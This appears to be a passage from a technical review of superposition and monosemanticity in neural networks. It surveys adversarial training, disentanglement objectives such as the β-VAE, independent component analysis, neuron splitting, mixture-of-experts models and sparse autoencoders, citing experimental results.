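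Adversarial training reduced superposition in the toy models, but eliminating it required attacks as large as 80% of the input's length. An attack of that size can replace most of the input, so training against it is not really a way to protect a network against small disturbances.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) examined which features toy networks drop under adversarial training. The networks had 20 dimensions and 100 features, of which 30 were strong and 70 were a thirtieth as strong. After adversarial training, the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested. With ordinary training, they kept all 100 at the two highest sparsities.

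Superposition fell because there were fewer features to represent, as with the L1 penalty. But the clean division between weak and strong features depends heavily on the design of the experiment. Attacks could be up to a tenth as long as the average input, or roughly five times the strength of an active weak feature. An attack could therefore erase or imitate any weak feature, so a network had little to gain from representing it.

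In image classifiers, the effect can go in either direction. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) fitted SAEs to a range of networks and estimated the number of "effective features" from how evenly the latents shared the total activation. Four equally active latents count as four features, but if one accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, they count as about 1.2.

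Adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features in networks that distinguished only two classes, and reduced it by up to 60% in networks that distinguished ten. It generally reduced the number in narrow networks and increased it in wide ones. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, early layers lost up to half of their effective features while late layers gained up to four times as many. The estimate depends on the quality of the SAEs and doesn't measure overlap directly, but these results make it unlikely that adversarial training reliably reduces superposition. Elimadi's networks, which have five features for every dimension, resemble the cases in which capacity is scarce.

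Bereska and colleagues also tested dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. It reduced the number of effective features by up to half, and accuracy fell too. They suggest that each remaining feature spreads over several neurons so that it survives when some of them are off, which leaves less room for other features. If so, dropout can reduce superposition while making individual neurons more mixed.

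## Training for disentangled factors

Disentanglement methods train a representation so that each coordinate tracks one factor of variation, a property such as an object's position, size or colour that differs across the data. These factors correspond to features, but they are usually few and almost always present. Every photograph of a car has some viewing angle, for example, whereas most texts contain no French. The methods also usually assume at least as many coordinates as factors, so they mainly show what training can achieve when the representation is already wide enough.

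### The β-VAE loss

The best-known objective belongs to the β-VAE, a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE). An encoder compresses an input x into a short list of latents z, and a decoder rebuilds x from them. For each latent, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives μ + σε, where ε is random Gaussian noise. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

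The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the original input, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second term, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over latents for the input x. The prior, p(z), is fixed, with each latent an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far q(z|x) is from the prior. For one latent it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. The latent is then noise that carries no information about the input.

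Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, treat the KL term as an upper bound on the information that the latents carry, so β sets the penalty on that information. If a latent's means and noise together have variance 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the latent's average KL term is −ln σ. Halving σ from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore raises the KL term by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (one bit).

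To see which factors a model encodes when capacity is limited, Burgess and colleagues sent the true factors of simple drawn shapes through a channel and gradually raised its capacity. Below 5 nats, the model transmitted only position, presumably because drawing a shape a few pixels off causes a large reconstruction error. Size followed at about 6 nats, and shape and rotation came later. A high β limits capacity and therefore discards factors, much as an L1 penalty does.

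Burgess and colleagues suggest that the noise, unlike a limit on information, explains why each factor should get its own latent. An important factor should get less noise than an unimportant one, and since the encoder sets the noise separately for each latent, it can treat two factors differently only if they occupy different latents. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) support this by showing mathematically that the separate noise pushes the decoder towards locally orthogonal directions, similar to those of principal component analysis. But when two factors are equally important, such as horizontal and vertical position, this does not favour separating them over using two diagonal mixtures of them.

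Later methods penalise dependence more directly. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) splits the average KL term into three parts: the information the latents carry about the input, the statistical dependence among the latents (their total correlation), and each latent's deviation from its prior. Raising β increases the penalty on all three, including the information the decoder needs. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) keeps the ordinary VAE loss and adds a penalty on total correlation alone. *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017) pulls the latents' covariance matrix towards that of the prior, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

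### Why decorrelation does not find the axes

Many training methods use a covariance penalty, which takes little compute. Decorrelation removes the covariance between coordinates, and whitening also gives each coordinate variance 1, but neither determines which coordinates are the true factors.

Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent Gaussian factors, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₂ − s₁)/√2. Each has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. A whitening penalty is therefore zero for both (s₁, s₂) and (u, v), even though u and v each mix the two factors equally. No statistic could distinguish the two pairs, because the joint density of s₁ and s₂ depends only on s₁² + s₂², which a rotation leaves unchanged, so u and v are also independent.

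Now let each factor be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The rotated coordinates still have variance 1 and no covariance, but they are no longer independent, because v is zero whenever u is nonzero. Kurtosis, which here is the average fourth power, shows the mixing, since it is 1 for each true factor and 2 for u and v.

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses such differences to find the axes. It assumes that the data are a linear mixture, x = As, of independent sources s, with an unknown mixing matrix A. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, breaks the method into steps for a square, invertible A:

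1. Any such matrix amounts to a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation.
2. The covariance of x determines the stretch and the second rotation, and whitening undoes both.
3. The covariance contains no information about the first rotation. ICA looks for the rotation that makes the resulting coordinates as independent as possible.

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) states a theorem for equal numbers of sources and measurements: if at most one source is Gaussian, the data determine the mixing matrix A up to the order, sign and scale of the sources. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves a version that allows added Gaussian noise. It requires that no source contain an independent Gaussian part and that the columns of A be linearly independent. The columns cannot be linearly independent if there are more sources than dimensions.

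If the French and legal features were independent, ICA could find their directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), from the activations alone. The rows of the inverse of A are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), the same readout vectors that removed the interference between these features earlier. Sparse features suit ICA because they are far from Gaussian. A feature that is 1 or −1 on 1% of inputs has a kurtosis of 100, while an equal mixture of two such features has a kurtosis of only 51.5.

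### Locatello's impossibility theorem

ICA works because it assumes a linear mixture. Without an assumption of this kind, even non-Gaussian factors are ambiguous. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove this for any z made up of two or more independent factors with a joint density. There are infinitely many invertible maps f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor almost everywhere.

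One way to build such a map for factors spread uniformly between 0 and 1 is to convert each to a Gaussian variable, rotate, and convert back. The factor values (0.5, 0.84) become Gaussian values of about (0, 1). Rotating by 45 degrees gives (−0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives (0.24, 0.76). The new coordinates are still independent and uniform, but each depends on both factors.

Suppose the original factors were the size and hue of a drawn object. A second image generator could take the new coordinates, undo the map and draw the same object. Both generators would produce identical collections of images, so a method trained only on the images can't determine whether the true factors are size and hue or the new coordinates, which mix the two. The representation it learns must therefore be entangled with respect to at least one generator.

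This limit does not depend on width. The map f turns d factors into d coordinates, and adding dimensions would not remove the ambiguity. The limit on overlap, by contrast, applies even to someone who knows every feature direction exactly. Widening a layer can therefore make room for features, and labels or better assumptions can identify the factors, but neither solves both problems.

The theorem covers arbitrary generators, but real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues tested six methods on seven image data sets, training more than 12,000 models with different penalty strengths and random seeds. All models had ten latents, while the data sets had few factors (dSprites has five), so width was not the constraint. The choice of objective explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Adding the penalty strength raised this to 59%, and the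 random seed accounted for the rest. Settings chosen by their score on a different data set and metric matched or beat randomly chosen settings only 54.9% of the time. The metrics also do not always agree, according to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

The penalties made the noisy samples of the latents less correlated. However, researchers normally use the latents' means as the representation, and these generally became more correlated as the penalty rose. The exception was a method that penalises the covariance of the means directly. Noise can easily make the samples less correlated than the means. For example, if two latents have identical means with variance 0.01 and independent noise with variance 0.99, the samples have a correlation of 0.01 and the means a correlation of 1.

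### Nonnegative activations with an energy cost

Extra constraints on the representation can remove the ambiguity. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) takes two from the brain, where firing rates cannot be negative and activity uses energy. The paper measures energy as the average sum of squared activations.

Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, are uniform between −1 and 1. A neuron that represents one of them needs a constant of 1 added to keep its activation from going negative. Its energy, measured as average squared activation, is then 1/3 (the factor's variance) plus 1, so two such neurons use about 2.67. If the neurons instead represent the mixtures 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂, the variances are the same, but each neuron needs a constant of 1.4 because its activation can fall to −1.4. The total energy is then about 4.59,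 which is 72% more for the same information.

Whittington and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, energy is lowest only when every neuron responds to at most one factor. They extend the result to networks that receive only mixtures of the factors. This extension requires orthogonal mixing directions of equal length, readout weights of fixed size, and at least as many neurons as factors.

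A later correction to the paper adds the condition that the activations be a linear function of the factors. The counterexample uses four neurons for two factors. One neuron fires when u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 is positive, another fires when u is negative, and the other two do the same for (e₁ − e₂)/√2. No neuron needs a constant, and the total energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear representation with readout weights of the same total size. Every neuron mixes the two factors, but four neurons aligned with e₁ and e₂ in the same way would also use 2/3, so energy doesn't favour separation here.

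This matters because ReLU networks can form such pairs. The evidence for nonlinear networks is experimental. On data with six independent factors, networks with the constraints learned a separate group of neurons for each factor, and removing any one constraint left neurons that mixed factors. Deep ReLU networks also separated the factors, but only in their later layers when the input was a nonlinear function of the factors. On Shapes3D, a standard set of images with six factors, VAEs with these constraints generally scored higher than any β-VAE in the comparison. A sparsity penalty did not disentangle the factors in the linear networks, so nonnegativity seems to have had an effect that sparsity alone could not produce.

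### Range independence

Factors need not be statistically independent for separate neurons to be the optimal way to encode them. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) derives the conditions under which separate neurons are optimal for any finite data set. It studies a linear autoencoder with nonnegative activations, more neurons than factors, and a penalty on both activity and weights.

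Whether separating or mixing factors is optimal depends on the constant that keeps a mixed neuron from going negative. Let two uncorrelated factors each range from −1 to 1. Separate neurons need constants of 1 each, and the squares of these constants sum to 2. A neuron that responds to s₁ + s₂ needs a constant of 2 if both factors can be at their lowest together. Its square is 4, so separation gives the smaller total. If the sum of the factors never falls below −1.2, the constant is 1.2 and its square is 1.44, so mixing gives the smaller total. Other mixtures depend on other combinations of extreme values. Separation is optimal whenever every such combination occurs, a condition called range independence, even if the factors are correlated. The exact condition is somewhat weaker, and in one demonstration removing a single data point switched the best representation from separate to mixed.

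The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks. In one task, a network saw an image with one bright pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and where it was within that region. Dropping extreme combinations from the training data made neurons mix the two answers, but dropping combinations along the diagonal did not. At the same level of statistical dependence, correlations that kept the extreme combinations caused less mixing than removing those combinations did. Adding rare combinations to the training data might therefore do more to keep factors in separate neurons than removing correlations would.

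Sparse, non-negative features fit this account. A neuron that responds to the sum of two such features needs no constant, since both are often zero together. Its average squared activation exceeds the total for two separate neurons by twice the average product of the two strengths. Mixing therefore uses extra energy only if the features sometimes occur together. An energy penalty would do little to separate Korean text from web requests, two of the things that Bricken and colleagues' mixed neuron responds to.

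Other assumptions can make factors identifiable. Whittington and colleagues cite theorems for nonlinear mixtures that assume either an additional observed variable or both non-Gaussian factors and a generator that locally preserves distances. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) finds that a variant of range independence also keeps features stable in overcomplete dictionaries.

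### Decorrelation and monosemantic neurons in language models

Few researchers have tried to apply these ideas to language models. In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) added a decorrelation penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The penalty is the squared distance between a correlation matrix of the activations and the identity matrix. They fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three data sets, covering toxicity, the reframing of negative thoughts, and sycophancy.

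The penalty improved on plain DPO in all nine comparisons. On the toxicity data, the share of answers judged acceptable by GPT-3.5 rose from 44% to 56% for the base Llama 2 model, but only from 56% to 57% for Llama 3. An L1 penalty did slightly better than this one for Llama 3 on the toxicity data and worse in the other eight comparisons.

These gains are evidence that decorrelation helps fine-tuning, perhaps by reducing overfitting, but they are weak evidence that neurons became monosemantic. Yan and colleagues measured monosemanticity mainly by how dissimilar the activation vectors for different inputs were. Rotating every vector leaves those similarities unchanged, yet it can turn a layer of perfectly monosemantic neurons into a layer of mixed ones. A penalty that pulls a correlation matrix towards the identity has the same limitation, as the rotated Gaussian showed. Yan and colleagues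 also report greater variance across neurons, which depends on the axes and suggests sparser activity, but a sparse neuron can still respond to several features. Words associated with prominent neurons in the last layer formed sensible groups, such as "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked", but without a matching list from a model trained without the penalty, this doesn't show that the penalty was responsible.

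Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, did the opposite and trained models to have fewer monosemantic neurons, which each respond to a single feature. They had noticed that switching off a neuron specific to French harmed large models less than small ones, and proposed that large models do well partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. Their method finds neurons with unusually extreme activations, replaces those activations with the neuron's average, and reverses the gradient so that training weakens the response. The average score of BERT, an older language model, on a set of language tasks rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 with tuning. Image classifiers gained at most 0.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues did not test large language models.

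Their measure has a similar weakness. It divides the squared deviation of an activation from the neuron's average by the neuron's variance. If a neuron is 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 otherwise, its score when active is (1 − p)/p. Such a neuron that fires on 1% of inputs therefore scores 99, whether all of those inputs contain French or half contain French and half contain computer code. The method penalises rare, strong activations whether or not they are monosemantic.

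The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. A network could become less correlated and rely less on extreme activations, and both changes might help for reasons unrelated to monosemanticity. To determine whether decorrelation makes neurons more monosemantic, researchers would need to test individual neurons against known concepts in networks of the same width, trained with and without the penalty.

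### When the factors do not fit

Training alone can separate the factors when the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are factors, so Park and colleagues' claim that optimisation alone cannot restore independence is wrong in that case. Whittington and colleagues' networks had mixed neurons after ordinary training, but training with the constraints gave the factors separate neurons without widening the layers. If the factors are independent and mixed linearly, ICA can also separate them after training, using a linear map that adds no coordinates. The difficulty in such cases is finding assumptions that suit the data.

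This could well be true of Park and colleagues' images of neurons. A few dozen factors, such as cell density, the position of the mitochondria and the extent of cell death, would fit easily into 512 dimensions. An objective that stopped the CNN from erasing differences within each group might separate these factors without an SAE.

When there are more independent factors than dimensions, none of the positive theorems applies, and no linear readout can recover every factor. Keeping the original width then requires arguing either that only a small subset of the features has to be separate or that the features are sparse enough for a nonlinear readout. Language models may well have more independent factors than dimensions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fitted a dictionary of about 34 million latents to one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Roughly 65% of the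 latents were dead, but about 12 million remained in use.

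## Widening the network itself

If features outnumber dimensions, the most direct remedy is to train a wider network. But training may not separate the features even when the network has room for all of them. It can leave two features on one neuron while other neurons go unused.

### Mixed neurons with room to spare

In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues (2023) produced polysemantic neurons in small networks with at least as many neurons as features. The networks resemble the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, but training adds an L1 penalty on the activations, and each training input contains exactly one feature.

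Every feature starts with a small random weight to each neuron. The reconstruction error then pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pulls all weights towards zero by the same amount. If a feature's direction has a squared length of 0.6 and the penalty has strength 0.1, the upward push is (1 − 0.6) times the weight, so weights above 0.25 grow and smaller ones shrink. This threshold rises as the direction approaches length 1, until only one weight is left. So the neuron with the largest starting weight usually ends up representing the feature.

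Two features can start with their largest weights on the same neuron. If these weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training drives at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the negative interference, and both features stay on the neuron. With d neurons, any two features have a 1/d chance of starting on the same one, and half of those pairs have opposite signs. With n features, about n²/(4d) neurons should therefore end up mixed.

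Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed with this estimate. It gives 64 mixed neurons in a network of 256 neurons and four in a network of 4,096, which has 16 neurons for every feature. The expected number falls below one only with more than 16,384 neurons.

The mixed neurons remain because they do not increase the loss in this setting. The L1 penalty does not discourage sharing, and features that never occur together never cancel each other. If the features sometimes occurred together, training would tend to separate them, so the estimate is probably too high for such data. Lecomte and colleagues think the assumption that features never occur together is fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely coincide. Their later paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), reports that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental mixing.

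They suggest copying a mixed neuron during training, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and continuing to train in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. Every mixed neuron in these networks leaves another neuron unused, so the copy could replace an unused one and the layer wouldn't have to grow.

### Clean and mixed solutions with the same loss

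*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) studied how the starting point and the learning rate affect this outcome. The experiments used 512 features, each active on one input in 64 with a strength between 0 and 1, so about eight were active at a time. A fixed random projection compressed the features into 64 dimensions. The network passed these 64 numbers through a hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons and had to output the 512 original strengths. The hidden layer therefore had two neurons per feature, but the input remained a bottleneck.

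To measure how monosemantic a neuron was, they activated each feature alone at strength 1 and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all features. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1. One with responses of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.6, and one that responds equally to all 512 features scores about 0.002. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

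Networks trained at different learning rates reached nearly the same loss but had very different neurons. Low learning rates produced many neurons that responded to most of the features, and higher rates produced more monosemantic ones. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

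The monosemantic neurons all had moderately negative biases, so they did not respond to weak inputs, which are more likely to be interference than a real feature. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all biases at about −1, so that no neuron fired at first, and let weight decay slowly shrink the biases toward zero until neurons began to fire and learn. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that it did not affect the final loss function. These networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate. The best network trained with an L1 penalty had about as many monosemantic neurons but a higher loss.

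This is good evidence that the number of neurons doesn't by itself determine whether they are mixed. A wide enough network could reach the clean solution, but whether it did depended on the details of training. The negative start gave a slightly lower loss than the ordinary start with more than 512 neurons, and a slightly higher loss with between 256 and 512. With fewer than 256, it made no difference to the loss, although many neurons still became monosemantic.

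The network did not have to output each feature separately for its neurons to be clean. When the target was instead a second random projection of the features into 64 dimensions, which did not single out any feature, the negative start again led to roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature. The method was less reliable in a task that required absolute values, where it also needed slower decay or a high learning rate.

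#### The mixed neurons that remain

Even the cleanest networks kept a group of neurons that responded to most features. The group had 33 neurons when the input had 32 dimensions, 65 when it had 64, and 130 when it had 128. Together these neurons added between 0.09 and 0.16 of the feature's strength to every output.

Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons implement a linear map that is as close to the identity as 64 dimensions allow, which is essentially the best linear readout described earlier. Its average leverage is 64/512, or 0.125, which matches the size of the contributions. Because the map has rank 64, about 64 neurons are enough to implement it, and adding more would not improve it. The actual number was always slightly higher, and they could not explain why. These neurons help correct each estimate for the uncertainty that the narrow input creates, so their presence does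 not mean that the network failed to separate features.

This uncertainty also affected the dedicated neurons. In a typical network, they began to contribute when their feature's strength reached about 0.4. When features were four times rarer, which made interference less common, the threshold fell to about 0.3. Some features had two neurons, which let the network filter out weak readings, partly reproduce intermediate ones and reproduce strong ones almost fully.

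The monosemanticity score does not capture this interference because it is computed with one feature active at a time. On ordinary inputs, several other features are active and produce false readings. If this interference is roughly Gaussian, it exceeds a threshold of 0.4 on about 2% of inputs even with the best linear readout, whereas the feature exceeds 0.4 on about 1%. A neuron with a perfect score may therefore fire more often because of interference than because of its own feature, although most of the false responses would be weak.

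Extra neurons could not compensate for too many active features. The clean solutions began to disappear at about 16 active features, a quarter of the input's 64 dimensions, and almost none remained at about 128. Widening the hidden layer gave features their own neurons but did not change how much they overlapped in the input.

#### Wider layers in chess models

Transformers trained on chess games show a similar benefit from width. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested how well the best single neuron for each fact about the board tracked that fact. A model with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer scored 0.53. A model with 2,048 neurons per layer plus a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents had a similar total number of parameters but scored 0.45.

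Both models read and wrote vectors of 512 dimensions, so the gain came from the wider hidden layer. The gain was also larger than that from enlarging the whole model in proportion. Part of it could be due to chance, since a larger set of neurons is more likely to include a good match. Limiting how many neurons were active usually raised the score further, but the strictest limits did not always give the best result.

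### More neurons from the same number of weights

Jermyn and colleagues tried to widen the network with less computation by giving neurons fewer, randomly chosen connections, but dense layers achieved a lower loss for the same computation. Their task probably made this approach difficult because each feature was spread over all 64 inputs. A neuron connected to only 16 of them has to separate features whose typical overlap is 0.25 instead of 0.125.

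A later method splits neurons after training has already shaped them. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, proceeded as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network for 25 epochs (passes through the training data), until it has nearly converged.
2. Replace each neuron with two or four smaller ones. Divide the original incoming weights among them, so that no two of the new neurons share an input.
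3. Copy the outgoing weights to each new neuron, then remove the smallest weights in the network until the number of nonzero weights is back to its original value.
4. Train for another 25 epochs with the removed connections fixed at zero. Give the original network the same additional training for comparison.

The simplest test used 32 true-or-false inputs divided into eight groups of four, called clauses. The network had to report whether all four inputs in at least one clause were true. With eight neurons, the original network was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4% when the inputs of a clause stayed together, and to 88.7% when the split was random.

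A random split helps because two clauses can collide only in a neuron that receives all eight of their inputs. Kong and colleagues estimate that splitting neurons into α parts reduces such collisions by a factor of about α²ᵏ⁻¹ for clauses of k inputs, which is 128 here. But the split can also break up clauses. If each input goes to either half at random, all of a clause's inputs stay together in one original neuron out of eight on average. With eight original neurons, there is about a one-in-three chance that no new neuron receives the complete clause. This probably explains much of the difference between the two kinds of split, and the problem should shrink as the number of neurons grows.

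Kong and colleagues also measured interference. The features' total capacity rose, and the average similarity between neurons' weight vectors fell in all but one setting. Larger changes in either measure accompanied larger gains in accuracy. But the measures partly reflect the procedure, not just what the network learned. Two neurons without a shared input have perpendicular weight vectors whatever they learn, and doubling the number of neurons raises the limit on total capacity. Better evidence comes from the known clauses, which were easier to recover from the weights after a split that kept them together.

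The method also improved image classifiers, especially those with few neurons. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a network with 32 neurons split four ways performed as well as an ordinary network with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. The advantage shrank as the original network became wider, but it shrank much less when the number of classes also grew. Splitting neurons by grouping related inputs worked no better than splitting them at random, perhaps because the grouping did not find the real features.

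Width alone was not enough here either. Networks with the same number of neurons and nonzero weights generally did worse if the new neurons could share inputs, so Kong and colleagues credit the separation of the connections rather than the neuron count alone. The weight-sparse transformers discussed earlier gained from similar widening, but Kong and colleagues did not test their own method on transformers.

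### Mixture-of-experts models

Another way to add neurons without adding much computation is to leave most of them inactive, as mixture-of-experts (MoE) models do. In each layer, a router selects a few blocks of neurons, called experts, to run on each token. Neurons that are useful only for German text, for instance, need not run on French text.

Elhage and colleagues argued that mixture-of-experts (MoE) models should have less superposition. Suppose a network used compute only for neurons that fire, and one neuron responded to two independent features, each active on 1% of inputs. Replacing it with two dedicated neurons would add compute only on the one input in 10,000 that contains both features, which is also where the features would interfere in the shared neuron. Sharing would therefore have little benefit. Real MoE models get only part of the saving from skipping inactive neurons, because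 they run every neuron in a chosen expert, including those whose features are absent.

#### Toy models

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. An ordinary network used all 20 dimensions for every input, while the mixture-of-experts (MoE) versions divided them among four, ten or 20 experts. The ordinary network represented more features than it had dimensions. The MoE models stayed closer to one feature per dimension. Features in different experts did not interfere with each other, because each expert had its own dimensions and its own readout.

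The ordinary network had a lower loss than the MoE models at every sparsity level, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The MoE models reduced superposition partly by representing fewer features, as an L1 penalty does. In a smaller example with six dimensions, the ordinary network represented ten features and the MoE model eight. The models being compared had the same total number of dimensions, so the MoE models did less computation.

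The apparent benefit of having more experts is less certain. The models with 4, 10 and 20 experts ran 1, 2 and 5 of them at a time, respectively, and the formula for features per dimension divides by the number of active experts. If the router's weights in that formula sum to 1, as the description suggests, this division alone would lower the score for the models with more experts.

The starting point mattered in these models too. With ordinary random starting weights, 461 of 1,000 experts had no feature to themselves. The number fell to 335 when the router initially assigned each expert its own group of features. Experts tended to keep the most important features they received at the start.

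Routing could, in principle, remove superposition completely. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a model with a separate expert for every combination of active features. Each expert needs only enough dimensions for the features in its own combination. But with 100 features and five active at a time, this would take about 75 million experts, so experts in practical models have to handle many combinations.

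#### Neurons in real language models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared 12 language models, some mixture-of-experts (MoE) and some ordinary. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, they trained simple classifiers to predict the concept from the activations of one to 64 neurons. If a single neuron predicts a concept as well as many neurons do, that neuron is probably dedicated to the concept.

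In MoE models, one neuron was often almost enough, while ordinary models usually needed many more. Total parameter count does not seem to explain the difference, because OLMoE-1B-7B, which runs about one billion of its seven billion parameters per token, did much better than the ordinary model OLMo-7B. Models that ran a smaller share of their experts also had cleaner neurons. For example, Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%.

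The test favours MoE models in two ways. It chose the best expert for each concept, which gave these models many more candidates, and it used only tokens that the router had sent to that expert. If a concept's examples were split among several experts, the test would not count those that the chosen expert never received. The difference between the models is probably real, but it reflects the neurons and routers working together. The same neurons might look much less clean if they ran on every token.

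*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) reports the same advantage for features involved in adapting answers to a user. MoE models also did better than ordinary models from the same family on a related measure of how well a model separates these features, but Mixtral did worse than a Llama model with a similar number of active parameters.

Yang and colleagues point out that a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer is equivalent to a single wide layer in which the router sets most activations to zero. Many neurons in a selected expert can still be active at once, and each can mix several features. Their design, MoE-X, therefore uses ReLU neurons and routes tokens to the experts expected to have the fewest active neurons. It predicted text better than GPT-2, an older language model, and its neurons were easier to interpret than the latents of sparse autoencoders.

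#### Where the experts write

Clean neurons inside the experts do not necessarily keep features separate in the rest of the network. Each expert adds a full-width vector to the residual stream, so all the experts write to the same coordinates. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) measured how specific each coordinate of a layer's output was. As in Korznikov and colleagues' test of sparse transformers, a language model described each coordinate and applied the description to new passages. A coordinate scored high if its own description fitted it better than other coordinates' descriptions did. A standard MoE model scored 0.268, compared with 0.375 for an ordinary model.

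In a model called MoWE, every expert reads the whole input but writes to only one coordinate. MoWE scored 0.523, slightly above the 0.489 scored by a sparse autoencoder fitted to the ordinary model's outputs. These scores come from one trained model of each kind.

A rotation alone could cause a low score here, so a low score does not prove that features overlap. MoWE's residual stream has 768 dimensions like the others', and later layers can mix the coordinates again, so its high score does not show that it has room for more features. The experiment does show that a wide layer can have poorly separated outputs, and that restricting where its experts write can improve the separation.

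### What the extra neurons cost

Mankash and colleagues' models all have 19 layers and were trained on 10 billion tokens, so their resource requirements can be compared directly. The second row of the table is calculated for an ordinary model that the researchers did not train, with as many neurons as the MoE models. Computation is measured in multiply–accumulate operations, each consisting of one multiplication and one addition.

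| Model | Neurons per layer | Neurons run per token | Parameters (millions) | Operations per token (millions) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 455 | 455 | 103.5 | 133.2 | 2.452 |
| Ordinary, widened (calculated) | 6,144 | 6,144 | 352.5 | 382.2 | – |
| Standard MoE | 6,144 | 304 | 363.7 | 137.8 | 2.22 |
| MoWE | 6,144 | 304 | 274.2 | 133.4 | 2.417 |

The standard MoE model has 13.5 times as many neurons as the ordinary one but uses only 3% more computation, whereas ordinary widening would nearly triple the computation. However, the MoE model has to store 3.5 times as many parameters, and choosing among 768 experts takes nearly half of the computation in each of its expert layers.

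MoWE's outputs are more readable, but it keeps only a small part of the standard MoE model's improvement in loss over the ordinary model. With the same amount of computation, MoWE still predicts text slightly better than the ordinary model, but its loss is about 0.2 higher than the standard MoE model's.

Splitting neurons as Kong and colleagues did avoids the extra parameters, but the network has to store more activations, and any gain in speed depends on hardware that handles scattered weights well.

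## Learning an overcomplete dictionary from activations

Widening a network means training a new one, so a researcher studying an existing network can instead fit a dictionary to its activations. Nonlinear readouts can recover overlapping features when the feature directions are known, but nobody knows them for a real network. The researcher therefore has to estimate the directions and the feature strengths together.

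### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE converts an activation vector x of length d into M latents and then rebuilds x from them. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, this takes three steps:

1. The encoder subtracts a constant vector b from x. For each latent, it takes the dot product of the result with a readout vector and adds a constant.
2. A ReLU sets negative values to zero. The outputs are the latents, f₁ to f_M.
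3. The decoder multiplies each latent by a direction of length 1 and adds up the results, giving x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + … + f_M d_M.

Training adjusts the readout vectors, directions and constants to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty, which favours few active latents with small values. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by halving every latent and doubling the length of every direction, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

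Readout vectors and decoder directions often need to differ. For the French and legal features, the decoder should use the feature directions, while the encoder should use the readout vectors that remove the interference. Some SAEs use the same vectors in the encoder and decoder. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* shows that if these vectors also have length 1 and there are no biases, training pushes latents that are active together towards perpendicular directions. If French contracts were common, such an SAE would tend to learn the wrong directions for these two features.

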